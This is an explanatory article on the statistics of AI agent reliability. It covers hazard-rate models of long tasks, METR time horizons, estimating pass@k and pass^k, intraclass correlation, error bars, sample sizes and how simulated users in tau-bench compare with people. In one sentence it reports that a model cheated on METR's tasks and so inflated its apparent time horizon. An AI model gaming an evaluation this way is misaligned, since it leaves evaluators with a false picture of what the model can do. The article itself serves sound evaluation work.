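Clearer instructions helped all three models, but much of the improvement came from making the tasks easier. Because GPT-5's single-run success rate also rose, from 57.6% to 68.1%, the gap between its single-run and three-run rates narrowed only from 12 points to about 10. Kimi's gap widened slightly. Some of the gain may also come from knowing what this particular grader checks, which a real user wouldn't know.

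Feedback after a failure helped even more. In one test, a simulated user explained how the agent's work differed from the intended result, and the agent could retry up to five times. Kimi's three-run rate rose from 35.7% to 63.4%, compared with 49.6% when the agent learned only that it had failed.

In these experiments, clarifying the instructions helped every model it was tried on, while removing randomness made one of three models worse. This suggests that developers should check the instructions before adjusting the temperature. The results can't be used to rank the sources of variation, because the researchers tested the two changes on different groups of models.

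### From one step to many

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and a single failure ruins the run. The probability of getting through two steps is *p* × *p*, and for the whole task it is

P(success) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 70-step task only about half the time, because 0.99<sup>70</sup> ≈ 0.49. If the user needs an 80% success rate, the task can have at most 22 steps. Small improvements in each step matter a great deal on long tasks, since cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the number of steps an agent completes half the time from about 69 to about 690.

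It is hard to say how many steps a task has, so the philosopher Toby Ord measured length by the time a human would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. The agent's success rate then falls with task length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays. If *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, then

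P(success) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to 19 minutes, and at least 99% of the time on tasks of up to 52 seconds. Task length, *t*, is the time a person would take, and the agent might work much faster.

Ord found that this simple model fitted METR's data on research and engineering tasks well. One explanation, given in Forethought's version of the paper, is that a task consists of a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent that has worked for an hour without failing is as likely to get through the next hour as it was to get through the first.

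### When steps aren't independent

In practice, many mistakes don't ruin a run. A coding agent that mistypes a command sees an error message and can try again. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps ruin the run, and it will get through 70 steps 93% of the time. The *p* in the formula should therefore be the chance that a step leaves no unrepaired mistake.

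One mistake can make others more likely. In the split conversations that Laban and colleagues studied, models kept wrong early answers and patched them instead of starting again. An agent that misreads a file may similarly base its next ten steps on the misreading. If an agent's steps become less reliable during a run, it will succeed at long tasks less often than a formula based on its early steps predicts.

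When some tasks are harder than others, predictions based on the average success rate per step underestimate how many tasks an agent completes. Suppose half of the tasks consist of easy steps that work 99% of the time and half consist of hard steps that work 91% of the time. The average is 95%, which predicts a success rate of 0.95^20, or 36%, for 20-step tasks. The agent actually completes 82% of the easy tasks and 15% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. With 40 steps, the prediction falls to 13%, but the true figure is 35%, because the agent still completes two-thirds of the easy tasks.

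METR's data contain large differences of this kind. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a success rate of about 50% on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on around a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs (METR's usual number) would have ended the same way on only 3% of tasks.

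The time a task takes a human may be a poor measure of how many steps it involves. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

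Ord himself no longer thinks the hazard rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts a 2026 analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a parameter *k* to the model:

P(success) = 2<sup>−(*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

When *k* is 1, this is the original half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for humans. For an agent or person who succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, the formula gives these success rates:

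| Length of task | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The original model therefore underestimated success on long tasks and overestimated it on short ones. But a *k* below 1 doesn't prove that an agent becomes more dependable as it works. The curve compares success on short tasks with success on long ones, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Mistakes that lead to more mistakes would tend to push *k* above 1. They may still happen often, but other effects outweigh them in these data.

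### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The half-life corresponds to what METR calls an agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate *p* as

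*h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is a tenth.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for several models, taken from METR's data file in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
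| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
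| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Under Ord's original model, which assumes a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon would always be about a third of the 50% horizon. Here it is between a tenth and a quarter, which is further evidence against that assumption.

The early Mythos Preview could complete 17-hour tasks half the time, but a user who needed it to succeed 80% of the time would have had to keep to tasks of about three hours. In the earlier cost calculation, an agent had to succeed 75% of the time to break even on an hour-long task with hard-to-see mistakes. For work like that, the 80% horizon is a much better guide than the 50% horizon.

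The choice of success rate can also change which model looks best. Opus 4.6 had nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was also more than twice as long as Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon was only about 40% longer. The confidence intervals overlap so much that none of these differences is certain.

Some work requires a success rate of 99%, and the horizon at that level is almost unknown. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. METR would need many more very short tasks to determine which is right.

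Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers horizons above that length unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the estimated speed of progress moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Cheating can change the horizon even more. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, so METR endorsed neither figure.

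METR published newer results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times for the new set of tasks are estimates. In a separate test, METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its own research, and staff judged none of them good enough.

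Horizons seem to be much shorter for the work that AI companies give their own models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons at an 80% success rate. The estimates were 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Figures extrapolated from METR's data for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into time horizons, and because some of the tasks that employees assign may be impossible. Horizons also vary widely for a single model. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's own tasks, much longer than either estimate in the merge study.

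## The statistics of repeated runs

Suppose two agents both score 70% on a benchmark. The steady agent always solves the same 70% of the tasks, while the erratic agent has a 70% chance of solving any given task on each run.

Evaluators compare such agents with two measures. The probability that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks, is pass@k. The probability that all *k* runs succeed, averaged in the same way, is pass^k. With *k* = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. With five runs, the erratic agent has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.3<sup>5</sup> and a pass^5 of 0.7<sup>5</sup>, while repetition changes nothing for the steady agent:

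| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady agent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Erratic agent | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.168 |

A programmer with a good set of tests should prefer the erratic agent. The tests show which attempts have failed, so the programmer can rerun the agent until an attempt passes, and five attempts are nearly always enough. The steady agent would fail the same 30% of the tasks on every attempt.

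A company that answers customers' requests should prefer the steady agent. Customers can't rerun a refund that went wrong, but the company can learn which requests the steady agent fails on and send those to its staff. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for this sort of work. If a company can neither retry failures nor predict them, only the average matters, and both agents will fail 30% of its requests.

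The right *k* depends on the use. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of real jobs, recommends setting *k* to the number of attempts a user could realistically allow.

Real agents fall between the two extremes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 was fairly close to the steady agent, with a pass@1 of 66.5% and a pass^20 of 47.5%. Qwen3.8-27B was more like the erratic one, with a pass@1 of 51.7%, a pass@20 of 89% and a pass^20 of only 11%.

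These figures also show why evaluators have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Raising Opus 5's average success rate to the 20th power gives 0.03%, which would be right only if all the tasks were equally hard for the model.

### Estimating the measures from a few runs

An evaluator doesn't know an agent's true success rate on a task, only that it succeeded in *c* of *n* runs. From these numbers, *τ-bench* estimates the two measures as follows:

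pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, which is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs from the *n* that contain no failures. The evaluator then averages the results over all tasks.

It would be simpler to treat *c*/*n* as the success rate and raise it to the power *k*, but this shortcut is biased, meaning that it is wrong on average. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, so its true pass^2 is 0.25, and an evaluator runs it twice:

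| Successes | Probability | Shortcut | Unbiased formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The shortcut is too high because a lucky result raises the square more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The corresponding shortcut for pass@k is too low. In this example it gives 0.625 on average, but the true pass@2 is 0.75.

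An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 runs out of 10. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failures, so the unbiased estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 0.022. The shortcut gives 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or 0.168. The paper interprets the lower figure as a 2.2% chance of eight users in a row all having a good experience, but if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%.

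Ten runs are too few to establish the true success rate. If 8 of 10 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 97%, so the chance of eight successes in a row could be anywhere from 0.2% to 82%.

To compare the two methods, suppose the true success rate is exactly 80% and many evaluators each run the agent ten times. Their estimates of pass^8, which is really 0.168, would come out like this:

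| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased formula | 0.168 | 0.30 |
| Shortcut | 0.287 | 0.29 |

Both methods are too noisy to be much use on a single task. Averaging over 100 tasks of this kind reduces the noise to about 0.03, but the shortcut is still 0.12 too high, so the unbiased formula is better for a whole benchmark.

Making many more runs than *k* also helps. From the same 8 successes in 10 runs, the formula estimates pass^2 at 0.62 and the shortcut estimates it at 0.64, so the choice of method hardly matters.

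### Variation between tasks and within tasks

The two agents with 70% also differ in the source of their variation. Results vary between tasks because some tasks are harder than others, and within a task because runs differ. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's success rate on task *i*, and *p* is its average over all the tasks, then

*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *p<sub>i</sub>* + average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)

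The left side is the total variance of a pass-or-fail result. The first term on the right is the between-task variance, and the second is the within-task variance. The total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both agents. All of it is between-task variance for the steady agent and within-task variance for the erratic one.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-task share of the total:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

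The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 for the steady agent and 0 for the erratic one. Psychologists and medical researchers have long used it to check whether a test gives a person similar results on different occasions.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied it to agents in October 2025. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question in part of GAIA. They did the same with 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. GAIA has three levels of difficulty. The table gives their results, with within-task variances worked out from the other figures:

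| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Between-task variance | Within-task variance | ICC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.100 | 0.078 | 0.561 |
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.774 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.119 | 0.061 | 0.662 |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.745 |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.019 | 0.044 | 0.304 |
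| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.160 | 0.094 | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.735 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.496 |

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o's intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.304, so about 70% of the variation in its results came from differences between runs on the same question. GPT-5's ICC was twice as high, which Mustahsan and colleagues interpret as greater consistency.

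GPT-5 had a higher ICC than GPT-4o on those questions, even though its within-task variance was also about twice as high, meaning its results changed more from run to run. GPT-4o failed nearly every time, which left little room for variation within or between tasks. GPT-5 did well on some questions and badly on others, which raised its between-task variance even more than its within-task variance.

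On FRAMES, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o but had a lower ICC, mainly because its variance between questions was half as high. Its results also varied more within questions.

Mustahsan and colleagues advise developers to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. Developers who followed this rule would reject some real improvements. An agent that solves every task 99% of the time has an ICC of 0, because every task is equally hard for it. Developers can use the margin of error to judge whether a gain is real, and can measure an agent's consistency more directly by its within-task variance, which Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting.

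The ICC also tends to be too high when estimated from few runs, because luck makes some questions look easier than others. On level 3 of GAIA, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.428 after two runs per question and fell to 0.304 after 64. The estimate took about 32 runs to settle on level 3, compared with 8 to 16 on the easier levels.

### Error bars for a score

A standard error describes how much a score would typically change if somebody repeated the measurement. For a benchmark, that could mean running the same tasks again or drawing new tasks of the same kind. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the uncertainty about tasks in general has a between-task and a within-task part. If *B* is the between-task variance, *W* the average within-task variance, *n* the number of tasks and *K* the number of runs at each, then

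standard error for these tasks = √(*W* / *nK*)

standard error for tasks in general = √((*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*)

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. On 500 tasks, the two agents that score 70% have these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Agent | Runs per task | For these tasks | For tasks in general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
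| Steady | 10 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Erratic | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Erratic | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Repeating a task with the steady agent adds no information, because each task always ends the same way. Its score on new tasks could still be a few points higher or lower. For the erratic agent, one run of a new task adds as much information as another run of an old one.

For most agents, repeated runs make the estimated success rate more precise, but only up to a point. Miller considers an agent whose success rates on different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its average score on a benchmark serves as an estimate of its success on tasks in general. Running each task twice instead of once cuts the variance of that estimate by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

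The appropriate standard error depends on the claim. A company that has written tests for its 50 most common requests mainly wants to know how an agent does on those 50. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares such a test to a driving theory test with published questions. But most people who read a coding benchmark care about code outside it. For them, error bars that only reflect differences between runs are too narrow, and Wang criticises a prominent agent benchmark for using them.

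Even the wider error bars are valid only if the tasks are a random sample of the work people care about, and benchmark builders usually pick tasks by hand. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

A large number of results can also make a score look more precise than it is. GPT-5 answered 50 FRAMES questions 64 times each, producing 3,200 results. If these were independent, the margin of error would be ±1.5 points. Mustahsan and colleagues report ±8.5 points, because there were only 50 questions.

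One way to get a suitable interval is to resample whole tasks, as *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes for comparing two methods. The evaluator draws tasks at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the runs of each drawn task together, and calculates the difference between the methods. After repeating this 10,000 times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

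Tasks can be related to each other too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score tripled. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar adjustment because its 97 tasks come from 15 industrial cases.

These formulas are also unreliable on small benchmarks. If an agent passes all 20 tasks in a test, both variances are zero, so the standard error is too, even though the agent could easily fail a 21st task. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against such error bars for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

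Lowering the temperature is a poor way to shrink the error bars. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, it would always answer correctly where that chance was above one half and never where it was below. Miller calculates that the within-task variance would disappear, but the between-task variance would triple from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance would not change, and repeated runs could no longer reduce any of it.

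### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer has changed an agent and wants to know whether the new version is better on a fixed set of 500 tasks. The average within-task variance is 0.1 for both versions, and the developer cares about differences of 2 percentage points or more. By convention, the test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of 2 points.

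Miller's formula for planning a test includes a term for differences between tasks, which drops out when the tasks are fixed. If δ is the difference to detect, the number of runs each version needs at each task is

*K* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × 2*W* / (*n*δ<sup>2</sup>)

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With the developer's figures,

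*K* = 7.85 × 0.2 / (500 × 0.02<sup>2</sup>) = 7.85

The developer therefore needs 8 runs per task for each version, or 8,000 runs in total. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate 9 runs for a 2-point difference, using a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of the whole benchmark, compared with 1.4 points in this example.

The number of runs needed per task grows with the square of the desired precision. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs per task, while detecting a 1-point difference takes 32.

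If the developer runs each version only once, a real 2-point improvement has a 17% chance of reaching statistical significance. With one run each, an observed difference must be about 4 points or more to count as significant, so a 2-point improvement that passes the test will look at least about twice as large as it is.

Eight runs per task are enough to compare the versions on these 500 tasks, but not on tasks in general. The new version may do better on some kinds of task and worse on others, so the result could change with a different set. Suppose the difference between the versions' success rates has a standard deviation of 20 points from task to task. With 8 runs each, the test could reliably detect a difference of about 3.2 points for tasks in general. Even unlimited runs would lower this only to 2.5 points. To detect 2 points with 8 runs each, the developer would need about 1,300 tasks.

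It helps to give both agents the same tasks and compare their results task by task. If one agent gets an easier set, it will look better than it is, but on a shared set the difference in difficulty largely cancels out. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half of them:

| Method | Difference needed for significance |
| --- | --- |
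| One run each, treating the scores as unrelated | 11 points |
| One run each, compared problem by problem | 8 points |
| Averages of many runs, compared problem by problem | 2–4 points |

The last row is so much better because mostly the same problems are hard for each model. Once the comparison accounts for this shared difficulty, most of the remaining noise comes from differences between runs, which averaging removes. Wang found the same pattern for most pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. The pattern may not hold for tests of writing or advice, or for two models with very different strengths.

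When total runs are limited and more tasks are available, adding tasks usually reduces the standard error of the average score more than repeating runs does. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to spend 400 runs when the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. But an evaluator who runs every task once can't estimate pass^k or tell which tasks are unstable.

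### A steady score with unstable tasks

The repeated runs of SWE-bench Verified showed that total scores can be much steadier than results on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for coding assistants with 16 scenarios. An agent goes through each scenario twice, once with a neutral simulated user and once with an irritable one, for a total of 32 cases. The agent's overall score is the average of six measures. Five are a language model's ratings of the agent's work and conduct, and the sixth is the share of cases that pass automated checks.

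The researchers ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model, five times under identical conditions. Its overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. The results of the automated checks were much less stable:

| Passes in five runs | Number of cases |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Half of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others. The average pass rate was 72.5%, close to the two agents' 70%, but pass@5 was 97% and pass^5 was 47%. The ICC was about 0.37, so most of the variation was between runs of the same case.

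Gains and losses in different cases again cancel out, and the automated checks have a weight of only one-sixth in the overall score. If the cases vary independently, the pass rate alone should have a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs. Podivilov and colleagues found that the checks still accounted for about 60% of the variation in the overall score.

The stable score is good enough to show that Claude Opus 4.7, at 81.5, did better than GLM-5.1, but it is much less useful to a developer who wants to know what a change has broken. Podivilov and colleagues run the benchmark every night to catch such faults. With the instability they found in GLM-5.1, about eight of the 32 cases would change outcome from one night to the next even if the agent stayed the same. About four would look like new faults and four like repairs.

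When a case's result changes, the developer can run that case several more times. A drop from five passes in five runs to one probably means the developer's change did some damage, but a drop from three to two gives little reason to investigate.

The standard deviation of 0.9 is uncertain because it comes from only five totals. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.6 to 2.7. Wang shows that results for individual tasks give a much better estimate of this kind of noise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the individual results.

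### When no failures turn up

Some failures are so rare that an agent may never show them in testing, such as deleting a customer's account by mistake. No failures in a test doesn't mean a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

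(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

For large *n*, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. After 300 such runs the limit is about 1%, and after 30 it is about 10%.

At the 0.1% limit, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would make the mistake ten times a day. An evaluator would need 300,000 runs without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

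The rule also applies to perfect scores on ordinary tasks. If an agent solves a task in all 20 of 20 runs, its estimated pass^20 is 100%. But an agent that fails 14% of the time would still have a 5% chance of solving all 20.

The runs have to be independent, and repeating the same tasks doesn't count as testing new ones. Suppose an agent goes through 300 tasks ten times each without a failure. Its average failure rate on those 300 tasks is probably below 0.1%. But the agent might always fail on one kind of request that makes up nearly 1% of real use, and 300 randomly chosen tasks would have about a 5% chance of missing it, however many times each was run. To show that the failure rate for requests in general is probably below 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 different tasks, drawn at random from real use, with no failures.

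## Simulated users and how far they resemble real ones

Measuring an agent's consistency takes many runs, and each run of a conversational task needs a user to reply, usually a simulated one. Two studies from 2026 tested how realistic simulated users are by replacing them with people in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Agents tended to do better with simulated users than with people, and the simulated users resembled some groups of people much more closely than others.

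### Why recordings can't replace a user

Recorded conversations with real users can't show how those users would reply to a new model, because they only contain replies to the old one. If the old model wrote a birthday poem straight away and the new one asks who the poem is for, the recording doesn't include the user's answer. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* gives this as the reason researchers still rely on simulated users. Scoring only the new model's next message would favour models that answer immediately, because the benefit of a good question comes later in the conversation.

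People can answer any question, but they cost much more than simulated users. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between people and models at $5.33 to $6.50 each. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents.

### A τ-bench task from start to finish

Each task begins with an instruction that only the simulated customer sees. In one example from *τ-bench*, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

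The agent has the shop's policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The customer can't see the database or the agent's tool calls. Under the policy, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Mei can't do both. The agent has to find the order, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both figures, and process the return. The conversation ends when the simulated customer sends a stop signal, and the agent can take at most 30 actions, counting messages and tool calls.

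A program then compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The run passes only if both checks succeed. Mei can word her request differently in every run because neither check depends on her wording.

This method requires instructions that allow only one correct outcome. If Mei's instruction didn't state a preference, she might choose the exchange in some runs, and the agent would fail for doing what she asked. The benchmark's designers therefore tried out each instruction with an agent and revised it until they found no ambiguity. The check can still pass an agent that breaks the policy by processing the right return without first asking Mei to confirm it, because the database ends up the same.

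When the designers removed the policy document, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks. The retail rules are closer to common sense, so those tasks mainly test conversation and tool use.

### What its successors add

The simulated customer in the original benchmark can only talk, but *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also lets the customer act. For example, a customer whose mobile data has stopped working has a simulated phone, and the agent must talk them through steps such as turning off airplane mode. When the agent could operate the phone itself, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Much of the difficulty therefore came from having to guide the user, which a test without a user can't measure.

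The phone also makes the simulated customer more reliable, because it reports its actual settings and leaves the customer less room to invent them. Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a sample for mistakes by the simulated customer. They found mistakes in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones, but in only 16% of the new phone-support ones. In 13% of the airline conversations, the mistake made the task impossible even for a perfect agent.

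Later versions vary how the customer communicates. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) replaces text with speech and gives simulated callers different accents, realistic background sound and natural turn-taking. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) builds on that simulator and controls when the caller intervenes, for example while the agent is using a tool. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional customers and covers ten kinds of service. These additions test agents in new situations, but establishing whether simulated customers behave like real ones requires comparing them with people.

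### Putting people in the customer's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks. Three different people did each task, and the agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

They compared the simulated customers with the people on four measures of behaviour:

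- **Communication style** covers the length and politeness of messages, and habits such as using dashes.
- **Information pattern** covers how much customers reveal and how early, including details such as order numbers.
- **Clarification** covers questions, objections, and expressions of certainty or doubt.
- **Error reaction** covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.

Each measure averages several features that a program counts with word lists and text patterns. If a feature has the value *M* for a simulator and *H* for people, then

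match = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o used a polite expression in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, a match of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, a match of 7.

Two more measures concern results. For the first, the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers. If these rates are *h<sub>b</sub>* and *s<sub>b</sub>* in group *b*, which contains a share *w<sub>b</sub>* of the tasks, then

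calibration error = Σ<sub>b</sub> *w<sub>b</sub>* |*s<sub>b</sub>* − *h<sub>b</sub>*|

The last measure is how closely a model's ratings of the agent agree with people's. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six measures, with the calibration error subtracted from 100. The "People" column shows how well the three groups of participants matched one another:

| Measure | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 (best simulator) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
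| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 60.3 |

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

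The right simulator also depends on its purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote very little like a person, but the agent's success rates with it were about as close to those with human users as the rates for different groups of people were to each other. An evaluator who only wants to estimate success rates would do better to look at the success-rate row than at the index, which also includes the use of dashes.

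### Too cooperative and too kind

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. One task, returning an air purifier, suggests why. The person gave only a name and postcode, ran into an error, and needed eight messages to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three. When the agent went wrong, simulated customers also tended to suggest something else, while a person might just repeat "Wrong reservation".

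The researchers' counts support this picture, but the measure of how customers react to errors is crude. It covers all of a customer's messages, not only those that follow a mistake by the agent, so it also includes customers who change plans for some other reason.

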